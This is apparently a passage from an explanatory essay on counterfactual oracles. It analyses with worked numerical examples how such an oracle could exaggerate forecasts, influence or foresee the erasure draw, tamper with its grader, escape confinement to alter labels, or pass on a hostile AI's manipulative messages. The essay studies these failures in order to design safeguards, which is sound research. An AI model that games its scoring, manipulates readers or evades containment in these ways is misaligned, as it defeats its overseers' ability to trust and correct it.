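| 1% | 0.099 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 0.009 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 4.1% |

A leak of 0.002 is small next to squared errors that can reach 1, but at an ε of 1% the oracle receives it 99 times for every score, so it counts for as much as a reward of about 0.2 in each erased episode. The reward from the leak grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty grows with its square and is therefore tiny when the exaggeration is small. Some exaggeration therefore always increases the oracle's expected reward, and ε determines how much exaggeration is optimal.

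In the original example, the lenders panic at 30%. With this leak, the oracle's best answer passes 30% once ε drops below about 0.4%, and the company fails. This can happen even if the oracle gains nothing from the bankruptcy.

Keeping the bias below one percentage point would take an ε of about 9%. In the cost model, that raises the total from about 2,000 to about 9,200, nearly all of it from lost answers. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on b, which the operators don't know, because they would fix any leak they knew about. A higher ε protects against leaks they haven't found.

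Multiplying the scores by a constant can also reduce the bias, without erasing more answers. At an ε of 1%, multiplying every score by ten reduces the bias to about 0.01, almost the same as raising ε to 10%. But the oracle gets no extra data, and its updates become larger and more erratic. Nor does this method help if the fault is in the grader and grows with the scores.

The operators might instead grade some read episodes by mistake, which could keep the forecast high even for a learner that does no planning. Suppose the simple learner starts with a forecast above 30%. The erased episodes pull its forecast towards 4%, while the wrongly graded ones pull it towards 97%, because the lenders have panicked. At an ε of 1%, mistakes in four of every thousand read episodes are enough to hold its average forecast above 30%. At an ε of 10%, it takes mistakes in 43 of every thousand.

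### The oracle's first answers

A newly built oracle knows little, and when ε is small, few of its early answers are erased, so people read nearly all of them. Trazzi, who had also objected to the zero rewards, worried that an oracle still trying out answers might by chance produce a message that persuades its readers to release it, and that people would probably read it. Another participant in the discussion thought the odds infinitesimal, since nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such a message.

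That seems right for random text, since the chance of typing one particular sentence of 100 characters at random, using only letters and spaces, is about 1 in 10¹⁴³. But an oracle built from a language model already writes fluently, so its early answers would be far from random. An answer can also do harm without being clever. Suppose the simple learner starts with a forecast of 40% and the lenders trust it from the first day. Three erasures in a row in which the company survives bring its forecast down to about 29%, just below the level at which lenders panic. At an ε of 1%, three erasures take about 300 questions on average. People read the other 297 forecasts, and about 288 of those companies fail, compared with about 12 if nobody had asked.

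Dai replied to Trazzi that operators could first train the oracle until it is a useful predictor, then use online learning to keep up with later changes. Trazzi agreed that this should work. In the example, the operators would hide the first few forecasts without ruining anyone.

Training first also lowers the total cost. The cost model assumed that every read answer has only the error that remains after all 1,000 scores, which is accurate only if the erased episodes come first. If the operators spread the erasures evenly, early readers get much worse answers. Even if a bad answer is never worse than no answer, the best constant ε is then about 2.3% and the total cost is about 5,000 rather than 2,000. The operators could erase the first 1,000 answers and then stop if the world never changed, but in a changing world they need to keep erasing some.

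The first phase can use historical records, which are cheap and quick to use because the outcomes are already known. It can also use live questions with every answer hidden, which is slower but reflects current conditions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes online training on hidden predictions as expensive and time-consuming, and says it gives up some chances to learn. Christiano is more hopeful about the amount of data needed. In his post on Arbital comparing this kind of oversight with ordinary training data, he suggests that a sophisticated learner could also learn from the unlabelled cases, and would then need about as much data as a system with no labels. That would make k small, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for outcomes.

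### Chains of questions

Some uses of an oracle need a chain of linked answers, which is rarely erased in full if each answer has its own random draw. If three answers must all be erased and each has a 10% chance, only one chain in 1,000 gets a score. A single draw for the whole chain would raise that to one in ten, but some proposals depend on people reading part of the chain while the rest stays hidden.

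Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design in 2019 in the thread under Armstrong's *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. When the draw erases an answer, a person has to answer the same question and may ask the oracle subquestions along the way. Each subquestion has its own erasure draw and is handled the same way. An automatic system then compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one, and the oracle's loss is the distance between them. The hope is that the oracle learns to give in one step the answer a person could work out with a lot of help from the oracle.

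Dai asked whether this brings manipulation back. The person reads the answers to some subquestions before the main answer is scored, so the oracle could slant them to make the person's conclusion more predictable, as in the example of the company and its supplier. Christiano replied that this shouldn't matter if the oracle optimizes only for its score on the current question. If it optimizes for more than that, he thought, asking it several questions in any arrangement is already a problem.

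Hubinger's stricter version rewards the oracle only if the answers to all subquestions are erased too, so that none of its answers can have influenced the person. He accepted that the oracle would then very rarely get a reward, and proposed two changes for an oracle that needs training data. One is to raise the erasure probability with each subquestion. For a chain of three questions, erasure chances of 10%, 50% and 90% would fully erase 45 chains in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 at a constant 10%. The higher rates apply only after the first answer has been erased, so people can still read 90% of the main answers.

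The other repair is to increase the reward exponentially with the depth of the erasures, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. In a three-question chain with a 10% chance of erasure at each step, the reward has to grow more than fifteenfold per step, which makes a complete erasure worth over 225 times as much as a single erasure. This changes the oracle's incentives, but complete erasures still occur in only one in 1,000 chains, and each one now produces a very large update.

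Dai then raised a more basic difficulty, which is that if every subquestion is erased, people have to answer all of them without the oracle. Real questions split into several subquestions. With two at each step, three levels contain seven questions. If each has a 10% chance of being erased, all seven are erased once in ten million attempts. As levels are added, the oracle is soon predicting the result of more work than people could finish. Dai suggested that it might as well predict what some people would write after thinking for a while on their own, which needs only one erasure. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point.

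Hubinger next proposed keeping the original rule, with the oracle's help available for subquestions, and changing the loss. He subtracted the average loss on the other erased questions in the same tree from the loss on each answer. The losses then add up to zero, so copies of the oracle working on different questions can't all gain by making the person more predictable. But Hubinger himself pointed out that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer whose loss is being adjusted, so gradient descent makes the same updates with or without it.

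## Keeping the erasure draw beyond the predictor's reach

The calculations so far have assumed that the erasure draw takes no notice of the answer, that a hidden answer stays hidden, and that the grader reports the true score. The people who build an oracle have to make these things true, which comes to five requirements:

| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The draw does not depend on the answer | The oracle gaining by changing how often it is graded |
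| The oracle cannot foresee the draw | One answer for the grader and a different one for people |
| The draw comes after the answer is fixed | The oracle finding out the result, or revising its answer afterwards |
| The answer stays sealed until someone has recorded the outcome | A hidden forecast bringing about the outcome it predicts |
| The oracle cannot alter the grader | A high score for a wrong answer |

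### When the answer affects the draw

If the draw depends on the answer, P(E | o) is no longer a constant, and the oracle maximises a product:

𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S | E, o)

If the predictor can influence the erasure draw, it can raise its total score by giving up some accuracy to control the draw. It gains from being graded more often if scores are positive, and less often if they are negative.

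Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an honest answer averages 0.8 when graded. At an erasure probability of 1%, its expected score is 0.008. A worse answer that scores only 0.5 when graded but doubles the chance of erasure to 2% has a higher expected score, 0.010. If the grader gives penalties instead, a worse answer can have a lower expected penalty by making erasure, and therefore grading, less likely. An honest answer with a penalty of 0.2 when graded has an expected penalty of 0.002, while a worse one with a penalty of 0.5 that cuts the chance of erasure to 0.1% has an expected penalty of only 0.0005.

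Well-meaning staff could create this problem even if the oracle does nothing deceptive. They might decide that a serious warning is too important to hide, and send any forecast of 30% or more straight to the lenders without a draw. Under the squared-error rule, a forecast of 4% for the sound company has an expected penalty of about 0.0004, while a forecast of 30% has none because it is never scored. The oracle therefore minimizes its penalty by issuing a warning about every company, and 30% is the level at which the lenders panic.

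The same exemption would do no harm if the score were 1 minus the squared error, since an answer that skips the draw would then earn nothing. But this score would reward exaggeration if the staff were suspicious of alarming forecasts and sent them to the grader twice as often. When graded, a forecast of 30% for the sound company scores about 0.89 on average, against 0.96 for the honest 4%. With the doubled chance of grading, its expected score is 0.018, against 0.0096 for the honest forecast.

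So adding 1 to every score, which makes no difference to the best answer when the draw is independent, can change it completely when the draw isn't. Let c be whatever the oracle receives in a read episode, normally zero, and write s(o) for 𝔼(S | E, o). Then

𝔼(R | o) = c + P(E | o) · [s(o) − c]

The oracle gains from being graded more often when its expected score is above c, and less often when it is below. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the same oracle would benefit from more grading on questions it is more likely than not to get right and from less grading on the rest.

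Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "riggable" if an agent's behaviour can change its probability, and "unriggable" if it can't. Their example is a robot at a concert that first hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, then serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point for asking someone for ID, or if a human spot check finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The wristband is meant to determine which reward applies, but this is riggable because the robot decides who gets one. Its expected reward is about 0.50 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody.

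They also prove a result that covers the counterfactual oracle. If an event is unriggable, an agent that gets the same fixed reward whenever the event happens behaves exactly as if it believed the event impossible. If the event is "people read the answer" and the fixed reward is zero, the agent is an oracle that answers as though nobody will read its answer. The proof doesn't apply when the erasure draw depends on the answer, because the event is then riggable.

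### Paying for the episodes that nobody grades

The formula above suggests setting c to an honest answer's expected score, so that the oracle gains nothing by changing the odds of erasure. In the first example, the oracle would receive 0.8 in every read episode. The honest answer then scores 0.8 on average, and the answer that doubles its chance of grading scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.794. In the example with penalties, the oracle would receive a penalty of 0.2 in every read episode. The honest answer's average penalty is then 0.2 and the evasive answer's is 0.2003, so the honest answer is slightly better.

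This is a simple case of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a corrective reward. When an agent's reward is about to switch from one formula to another, the designers give it an extra reward so that it has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives this extra reward as the agent's expected reward under the old formula minus its expected reward under the new one. For the oracle, the old reward is the score and the new one is zero, so the extra reward is the expected score.

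That expected score is hard to know because it depends on how predictable the outcome is. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, the best forecast for a company with a 4% risk of failing averages 0.96, while the best forecast for a company with a 50% risk averages only 0.75. A flat reward of 0.86 for ungraded answers would leave the oracle with a reason to seek grading on the first company and avoid it on the second.

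The reward also has to match the oracle's expectation, even if that expectation is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers should calculate with the agent's model of the world when it differs from the true one. An oracle that expects to score 0.9 will treat a reward of 0.8 as a loss, whatever its past scores.

If the operators used the oracle's forecast to calculate its expected score and gave it that score in read episodes, the oracle would have an incentive to answer 0% or 100% instead of forecasting honestly. An honest forecast of probability o has an expected squared error of o(1 − o), so the reward would be 1 − o(1 − o). This is highest at 0% and 100%, and the oracle would receive it 99 times out of 100. For the company with a 4% risk, answering 0% would earn about 0.9996 on average, against 0.9616 for the honest answer.

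The operators could instead ask a separate estimator what each possible answer would score, and use that estimate as the reward. But the oracle would then be rewarded for agreeing with the estimator. At an ε of 1%, its best answer would be 99% the estimator's forecast and 1% the truth, so the operators might as well ask the estimator directly.

The remaining option is to fix the reward for ungraded answers before the oracle responds, based on past scores for similar questions. This reward will be slightly wrong, which limits how well the method works. If it is 0.1 below the honest score, the oracle still gains from an answer that doubles the chance of grading, as long as that answer lowers accuracy by less than 0.05.

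The payment matters for an oracle that plans, but some learners are safe without it. One is a reinforcement learner that skips read episodes and compares each score with the average of its past scores on the same question. In the first example, that average lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer scores above it, so the learner gives that answer more often. The other answer scores below it, so being graded twice as often only makes the learner drop it faster. Skipping read episodes and comparing scores this way has the same effect as paying the average in read episodes, which is another reason to skip them. The simple learner from earlier is also safe, because the chance of grading affects how fast its forecast moves but not where it settles.

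No compensating reward of this sort helps if the answer can influence which episodes the draw erases, as well as how many. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of these methods, describes the flaw in agents that treat the probability of a switch as fixed. Because such an agent ignores any drop in that probability, it will make the switch less likely if this makes the reward after it much larger.

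An oracle that receives its exact expected score in read episodes is in the same position. Suppose it says 0% about a company with an even chance of failing, and this answer somehow causes the episode to be graded only when the company is already safe, with a 2% chance of failure. The expected penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The episode may hardly ever be graded, but the score the oracle receives in read episodes makes up for that. A person who decides case by case which answers to hide, after seeing the day's news, could create this sort of link by accident.

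Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention that their corrective reward isn't stable. An agent would neither gain nor lose in expectation by deleting it, so the agent has no reason to keep it. Given these weaknesses, a corrective reward looks like a backup to making the draw independent of the answer, since independence is far easier to achieve than an estimate of what every answer would have scored.

### Knowing how the draw will fall

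An oracle might be able to foresee the draw even if it can't influence it. Suppose it always knows whether the grader or the lenders will get its answer. If it foresees the grader, it does best by answering 4%, but if it foresees the lenders, it can answer anything, because no answer affects its score.

The oracle's total reward is no higher than if it had answered 4% every time. Foresight differs in this way from influence, where the worse answer earns more reward. Foresight gives the oracle no reason to mislead the lenders, but it removes the only reason to be accurate when they will read the answer. Any other motive, however weak, can then determine what people read, and the graded answers will still look perfect.

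If the oracle can partly predict the erasure draw, its incentive to forecast accurately is proportional to q, the chance of erasure as it sees it when it answers. The earlier formula for a leaking reward still applies, with q in place of ε. In that example, a leak of 0.002 at an ε of 1% raised the best answer for the sound company from 4% to 13.9%. Suppose the oracle can now sort its questions into two equal groups, one with a 1.9% chance of erasure and the other with 0.1%, so that the average is still 1%. Its best answer is then about 9% in the first group and 100% in the second, and 19 out of every 20 graded forecasts come from the first.

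If q is zero for some question, the oracle has no incentive to answer it accurately. Armstrong and O'Rourke account for this in one of their methods for the concert robot. A human checks the IDs of a random 1% of people, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on those people. The chance that a check has taken place must never fall to zero, whatever the robot has seen so far. If that condition holds, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

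Making the draw after the answer is fixed prevents the simplest kind of foresight, because the oracle can't look up a result that doesn't exist yet. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues flip their coin after the question is submitted, but don't specify whether the result already exists while the oracle is working. If it does, someone has to keep it from the oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also shut the oracle down before anyone reads an unerased answer, so the oracle is never running while people react.

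### Where the randomness comes from

Sending every hundredth question to the grader would satisfy the first requirement, since the selection doesn't depend on the answers. It would fail the second if the oracle had access to the question number or anything else that let it keep count.

Ordinary software does better with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed determines every number in the sequence, so drawing after the oracle has answered helps less than it seems to. Cryptographic generators are designed so that nobody without the seed can feasibly predict the next number, even after seeing many earlier ones. A hardware generator measures physical noise instead, so if it measures after the oracle has answered, there is no seed for the oracle to find.

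There is little reason not to use a cryptographic generator for the erasure draw. A counterfactual oracle is a precaution against a predictor that might plan, and predicting the draw could help such a predictor. A secure generator is also a very small burden compared with giving up the erased answers. Christiano wrote on Arbital that researchers would probably never need a cryptographic generator to choose their training cases, which is reasonable for the systems he had in mind. A program that sorts photographs has no use for the state of a random number generator, and training doesn't reward it for working one out.

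The operators can check afterwards whether the draw has depended on the answers. They keep a log of every answer and every draw, seal the erased answers in it until the outcomes are in, and compare how often the draw erased alarming and reassuring forecasts. With an ε of 1%, a fair draw should erase about ten of every 1,000 alarming forecasts. It would erase 20 or more about 0.3% of the time, and one or none about 0.05% of the time. With 300 alarming forecasts the test is much weaker, because a fair draw would erase none of them about 5% of the time. The same test can detect that the oracle foresees the draw, but only once that foresight affects its answers. In the example with two groups of questions, the draw would erase only 0.1% of the 100% forecasts but 1.9% of the 9% ones. The operators can't tell from the log whether influence or foresight caused such a gap.

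### How tight the seal has to be

Manipulation doesn't necessarily become worthwhile if a few hidden forecasts reach the lenders before the outcome is known. The amount of leakage needed depends heavily on the question. For the sound company, the penalty is 0.0384 for an honest forecast and 0.0291 for a 97% forecast that everyone hears and that ruins the company, so the oracle can gain less than 0.01 by manipulating. If the 97% forecast stays hidden, the penalty is about 0.90. Ruining the company therefore becomes worthwhile only if about 99% of the hidden forecasts leak.

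The incentive is different for a company with an even chance of failure. Suppose its lenders panic at a forecast of 60%, and it then fails 97% of the time. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 60% has a slightly higher penalty if it stays hidden, but a lower one if it leaks, because the panic makes the outcome much more predictable. Once about 11% of the supposedly hidden forecasts leak, the predictor does better by forecasting 60%. Preventing leaks therefore matters most for uncertain questions, where a small exaggeration can decide the outcome.

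Information can get out by routes other than the sealed store, since a person who is refused an answer may ask again somewhere else. If the erased answer goes to a grader, it can affect the grader too.

### The grader as a physical machine

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that the counterfactual oracle is safe provided its answer can't manipulate the automatic grader. Their model assumes that at least one possible answer would persuade human readers to release the oracle, but it doesn't assume that any answer could manipulate the grader that reads it in their place.

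Alex Turner objected to this in the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Because the grader is a physical machine, the oracle's predictions might affect the number the grader reports. Turner thought that if the plan was to make the grader very hard to tamper with, it had the same problems as boxing (containing a dangerous system by restricting its contact with the world): "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you."

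Wei Dai replied that the grader could be a very small target for tampering. The oracle's answer would sit in a memory buffer, with minimal processing, until a simple distance measure compared it with the label. Dai agreed that tampering might still be possible, but thought the risk was much smaller than with ordinary reinforcement learning, or with labels that someone produces after seeing the answer. He asked whether Turner's objection was that the two risks were similar in size, or that the smaller one was still unacceptable.

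For a bankruptcy forecast, Dai's comparison seems right. The grader only subtracts one number from another and squares the result, so an answer can't sway it with an argument, as it might sway a lender. The operators can also limit how much the oracle could gain from a fault. If the system that updates the oracle rejects any score above 1, a false perfect score is at most 0.04 higher than the honest score for the sound company. Without that limit, if a faulty grader could report a score of 100, an answer with a 1% chance of triggering the fault would have a higher expected score than the honest one, even if it scored zero the rest of the time. Changing ε doesn't affect this comparison, because honest and false scores both arise only in erased episodes.

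Longer answers give the oracle more to attack. One entry in *Contest* proposed having the oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum, with a machine learning model scoring how similar its predictions were to the actual posts. The entry warned that if this model wasn't secure, the oracle might produce text that exploited it, and the operators might have to fall back on a simpler measure. A simpler measure is harder to fool but captures less of what makes a post good, so the operators would give up some usefulness for security.

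Christiano gave a different answer to Turner's objection, arguing that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering with the grader. If a trained oracle did tamper, he argued, this would be a failure of inner alignment, meaning that training had produced a system with a different goal from the one it was trained on. An oracle that gave itself a perfect score would stop being updated, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way.

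Dai reasoned from this that training might produce either an oracle that tries to reduce the actual distance between its answer and the label, or one that tries to reduce the number the grader reports. Tampering with the grader would help only the second kind. But the two behave identically in every episode where no tampering occurs, so the developers couldn't tell them apart by scores alone and would need some other method, such as examining how the system works inside. Dai thought at first that solving this problem would fully meet Turner's objection.

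He then saw that it wouldn't, because an oracle that aims only to reduce the actual distance can also do so by changing the label. It would have to escape its confinement first, which might be impossible, but it would still be looking for a way out. Dai concluded that the designers need an oracle that reduces its error while treating the label as something it can't influence, even if it can. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and thought it would be harder to train than he had supposed. For the sound company, such an oracle would answer 4% even if it had found a way to bankrupt the company from inside the sealed store.

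## What people do when an answer is erased

The oracle learns only from what happens after an erasure, which depends partly on what people do without the answer. Lenders without a forecast might carry on as before, hire an analyst, or ask the oracle again the next morning. Whatever they usually do becomes part of the world that the oracle predicts, and so affects the meaning of every answer that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the grader.

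The oracle can't be trained on outcomes that nobody records. In one of his entries to *Contest*, Dai proposed having an oracle predict future news, and warned that it couldn't learn to predict a disaster that destroyed the oracle or its training mechanism. Suppose a river floods a town in 4% of years, and one flood in four wrecks the office that keeps the records. Out of 100 erased forecasts, 96 precede a year without a flood, three precede a recorded flood and one precedes an unrecorded flood. The oracle learns a risk of about 3% instead of 4%, and its data leave out the worst floods.

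### Asking again

When an answer is erased, the most natural response is to ask again. Suppose the lenders ask on Monday, the draw erases the answer, and they ask again on Tuesday. Let E₁ be the erasure of Monday's answer and E₂ the erasure of Tuesday's. The operators want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the average outcome when nobody has read either answer. But the grader compares Monday's answer with what happened after the lenders read Tuesday's, so Monday's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), a forecast of an outcome that an oracle's forecast can still affect.

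One company in the experiment with 26 companies gives an idea of the size of the error. It makes a profit of 6 if investors read nothing and 4.2 + 0.6o if they read the answer o. Suppose that investors who lose Monday's answer always ask again on Tuesday but give up if that answer is erased too, and that the oracle can tell a repeat from a first request. Its best answer on Tuesday is 6, because the grader scores that answer only if it is erased and investors have therefore read nothing. At an erasure probability of 1%, investors nearly always read Tuesday's 6, which raises the profit to 7.8. Monday's best answer is therefore about 7.78 instead of 6.

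If the investors keep asking until they get an answer, and the oracle gives the same answer every time, the oracle learns what it would have learned without erasure. The investors always end up reading o, so the grader always compares o with 4.2 + 0.6o. The two are equal only when o is 10.5, the self-confirming profit. Changing ε doesn't help, and every erasure is still a burden on the operators.

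Occasional repeats do much less damage. If r is the share of erasures after which investors end up reading a repeated answer, training settles at (6 − 1.8r)/(1 − 0.6r):

| Erasures followed by a repeat that investors read | Answer the oracle learns |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| 10% | 6.19 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| All | 10.50 |

Repeating questions can do more harm in the bankruptcy example, because its lenders panic at a threshold. If the simple learner starts with a forecast above 30%, repeating the question after about 28% of erasures is enough to keep its average forecast above 30%, and most of the companies whose forecasts people read will fail.

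Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A sample entry in *Contest*, about Google's share price a month ahead, includes the same rule. If the programmers don't see the answer, they don't ask again for a month, "neither to this Oracle nor to any other". The ban has to last until someone records the outcome, which for the lenders is at the end of the year.

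People can ask again as often as they like after an answer they *have* read. Another entry in *Contest* uses this to prepare a candidate for a debate. The campaign asks the oracle how the debate will go, uses the prediction to coach the candidate, and asks again. It stops when the oracle consistently predicts a win or the draw erases an answer. After an erasure, the debate goes ahead with the coaching the candidate has already had. The erased prediction is about that same debate, so it can be scored fairly.

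A computer can easily refuse to repeat a question whose answer was erased, but people can rephrase the question. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to do this because they will want answers to all their questions. Suppose the draw erases a forecast that a company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt. A lender then asks how much of each $100 lent to expect back, given that the company would repay nothing if it failed. An answer of $60 reveals the 40% forecast.

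Hudson and Treutlein regard this as one case of a wider problem, which is that an oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected. People can learn about a hidden forecast from any of the other answers. When they do, the training data push the oracle towards self-confirming answers. Old forecasts can have the same effect. If lenders remember last month's forecast of 40%, hiding this month's won't restore the company's credit.

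The operators could use a single draw to cover every question about the company for the whole year. Each erasure would then remove far more answers, and somebody would have to decide whether the company's suppliers, industry and banks count as the same topic. The operators still could not hide forecasts made by other developers' oracles. The oracle would also be predicting the behaviour of people it had repeatedly refused to answer, who may not act like people who never asked.

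### Making an erasure look ordinary

Users may treat a very rare erasure as a sign that something has gone wrong, and they may be right to. Suppose technical faults lose one answer in 10,000. A missing answer is then about 99% likely to be an erasure if ε is 1%, but about 99% likely to be a fault if ε is one in a million. The lenders might reasonably stop trusting the system, or suspect the operators of suppressing bad news and call in their loans. The oracle would then learn how often companies fail when a missing answer alarms their lenders. Heitzig treats a refusal to answer as a baseline in which people have no information. A random refusal contains no information about the company, but it works as that baseline only if people believe it is random.

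Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* addresses this problem for designs in which an AI system has a tiny chance ε of failing to switch on. Armstrong worries that people might then decide that all their models of the world must be wrong and behave wildly, or that they might be embarrassed and switch the system on anyway, which amounts to asking again.

Armstrong's solution is to send the "on" signal through two stages. An ordinary stage blocks it 1% of the time. If it gets through, a rare stage blocks it with probability ε. The AI's counterfactual still refers only to the rare stage, but people can't tell which stage has blocked the signal. When they see a block, the probability that it came from the ordinary stage is

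0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

With ε at one in a million, that is about 99.99%. (The approximation holds only for very small ε. At an ε of 1%, the true figure is about 50%.) The people therefore behave as they would after an ordinary block, which happens often enough for them to have planned for it. The people need to be unsure which stage it was, but the AI can know.

If an oracle's operators used this method on 10,000 questions a day, users would lose about 100 answers a day at the ordinary stage and about one every 100 days at the rare stage. By the time a real erasure came, users would have had thousands of ordinary refusals to get used to. Armstrong notes that the method is no use if the rare event is very dangerous, such as the release of a hostile AI, because people would have to face what looks like the same event once in every hundred attempts.

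The two-stage block gives an oracle that learns from its scores little training data for the number of answers withheld. Operators who already withhold 1% of the answers could send all of the withheld ones to the grader, and get about 10,000 times as much training data without withholding any more from users. The block makes sense mainly where finding out the true outcome takes so much money or work, such as a long investigation, that operators can do it only rarely.

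An entry in *Contest* avoids the problem by making silence the normal state. A research team starts a project, and the oracle chooses when to send a warning that continuing would be dangerous or a waste of effort. In an erased episode, the warning never arrives. At the end of the project, the team records when it wishes the warning had arrived, and the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between the two times. Because the team expects to hear nothing until the warning, it can't tell during the project that the draw has erased it, so everything up to the time of the warning happens as it would in a read episode. This depends on the team recognising by the end what went wrong, and still being able to reach the oracle to record the time it would have wanted.

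### Acting out the question

Many useful questions are about things that won't happen unless somebody arranges them, so the operators have to commit in advance to arranging them if the answer is erased. In *Contest*, Armstrong gives the example of a funder who has a million AI safety projects to choose from and wants to know which team would do best. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a randomly chosen rival.

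If the oracle can be scored only when the random choice includes the team it named, each erasure has about a two-in-a-million chance of producing a score. That's enough for an ideal planner, which prefers the best team however small the chance of a score, but a system that has to learn from its scores would have almost none to learn from. The funder would do better to ask how well a given project would perform if funded. Each erasure then yields two scores, from which the oracle can learn which kinds of project succeed.

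Another entry has the same weakness in a more extreme form. After an erasure, a computer generates a random text of n bits and checks whether it answers the question. The oracle earns a point if the text is correct and the oracle predicted it. Predicting a correct answer raises the expected reward by 1/2ⁿ, so the oracle has an incentive to answer correctly. But for an answer of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, the increase is less than 10⁻³⁰ of a point.

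People can also do the work themselves after an erasure, so that the oracle predicts what they would have produced. Dai won the contest's prize for counterfactual oracles with questions of this type. When another participant wanted to know how important coffee is to the US economy, someone suggested asking the oracle for an essay. After an erasure, an expert would write the best essay possible, and a grader would score the oracle's essay by its similarity to the expert's. The reply pointed out that this gives only human-level answers.

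Another entry gets more from the oracle by having the users commit to waiting a week after an erasure and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

These commitments can save a great deal of work. If a report takes an expert a month and ε is 1%, then 100 questions yield 99 predicted reports for one month's labour. But the expert has to spend the whole month on the report. If experts usually spend an afternoon instead, the oracle learns to predict what an expert writes in an afternoon, and the other 99 readers get reports of that quality. The problem wouldn't show up in the oracle's scores, because they measure only how accurately it predicts the expert's report.

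Operators also shouldn't ask about actions they would be unwilling to take. In one of Dai's entries, a committee asks what would happen if it took some action, and takes that action if the answer is erased. At an ε of 1%, a committee that asks about 100 actions will take about one of them without seeing a forecast of the result. So it can ask only about actions it would be willing to take without a forecast, which rules out many of those for which a forecast would be most valuable.

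### Insurance against erasure

Keeping these promises and losing an answer both cost money. Participants in the contest suggested "erasure insurance", which is cheap because erasures are rare. At an ε of 1%, a customer who would lose $50,000 without an answer could insure against that loss for about $500 a question, plus the insurer's margin. Insured customers also have less reason to ask again.

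The same insurance can pay for the work that people have promised to do after an erasure. If one answer in 100 is erased, funding a million-dollar research effort would cost about $10,000 a question in premiums. The oracle would then predict what a well-funded team would have achieved, and users would read that prediction in the other 99 cases. One participant wanted to buy enough insurance that people could deal even with global threats after an erasure.

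But the payouts become part of the world that the oracle predicts. A lender who has just received a large payment may be more patient with a struggling company, so the oracle would learn a lower failure rate than uninsured lenders would face. The payment should therefore roughly match the loss, and it shouldn't depend on whether the company fails, since that would give the policyholder a stake in the outcome. A large enough payout would also give people a motive to tamper with the draw.

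### When a hostile system writes the answer

The participant who proposed messages to one's past self also saw a danger in them. Suppose a hostile AI takes control during the week after an erasure and can write the message. The oracle is supposed to predict the message, so an accurate prediction may be the hostile AI's text. People will read that text in a world where the AI doesn't yet exist, and it might persuade them to build the AI. Dai lists this problem in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* as "Reward Takeover on Real Earth", and notes that an unfriendly government could also take control of the data.

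This can happen even if the oracle has no goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will control the message. If the oracle samples its prediction according to each message's probability, readers get the hostile one 1% of the time. Reporting the single most likely message could be much worse. People might write any of a thousand messages, each with a probability of about 0.1%, but a hostile AI can deliberately write a predictable one. That message would have a probability of 1%, the highest of any, so the oracle would report it every time.

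A planning oracle adds another route. A hostile AI in control of the erased world could open the sealed store and make the outcome match the hidden answer, but only if that answer would help the AI when people read it. The oracle would then have an incentive to give answers that help the AI.

Forecasts of a single number are much less exposed. If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of deciding whether the company fails, the best forecast rises from 4% to at most 5%, a change the lenders would hardly notice.

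The danger also depends on how the hostile AI makes decisions. By the time it writes the message, the oracle's prediction has been erased, so nobody in its own world will ever read that prediction. Writing the message helps the AI only in a world where the prediction wasn't erased. Dai pointed out that it would have to give something up in its own world for that benefit, as in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, where a stranger who can predict your choices flips a coin. On tails, the stranger asks you for $100. On heads, the stranger gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Someone who has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, but people who would pay do better on average.

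An AI that cares only about the consequences of its actions in its own world won't write the message, but one that follows whichever policy would have been best before the draw probably will, because at an ε of 1% people read the prediction 99 times for every time the draw erases it. Lowering ε makes writing the message an even better policy for the hostile AI. Nobody knows how a future hostile AI would reason, but it would give up so little by writing the message that even a slight inclination to follow such policies could be enough to make it do so.

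The participant who raised the problem also described how messages could travel back through several oracles. Suppose people regularly use oracles that look 30 days ahead, and a hostile AI will arise by itself on day 100. A question asked on day 75 covers the period up to day 105, so its answer can carry a message from the AI, and people who follow that message might create the AI on day 75. A question asked on day 50 covers the period up to day 80. If the draw erases its answer, people will probably still read another oracle's answer on day 75, so the AI will exist in time to write the message for day 50. The message can get from day 50 to day 25 in the same way.

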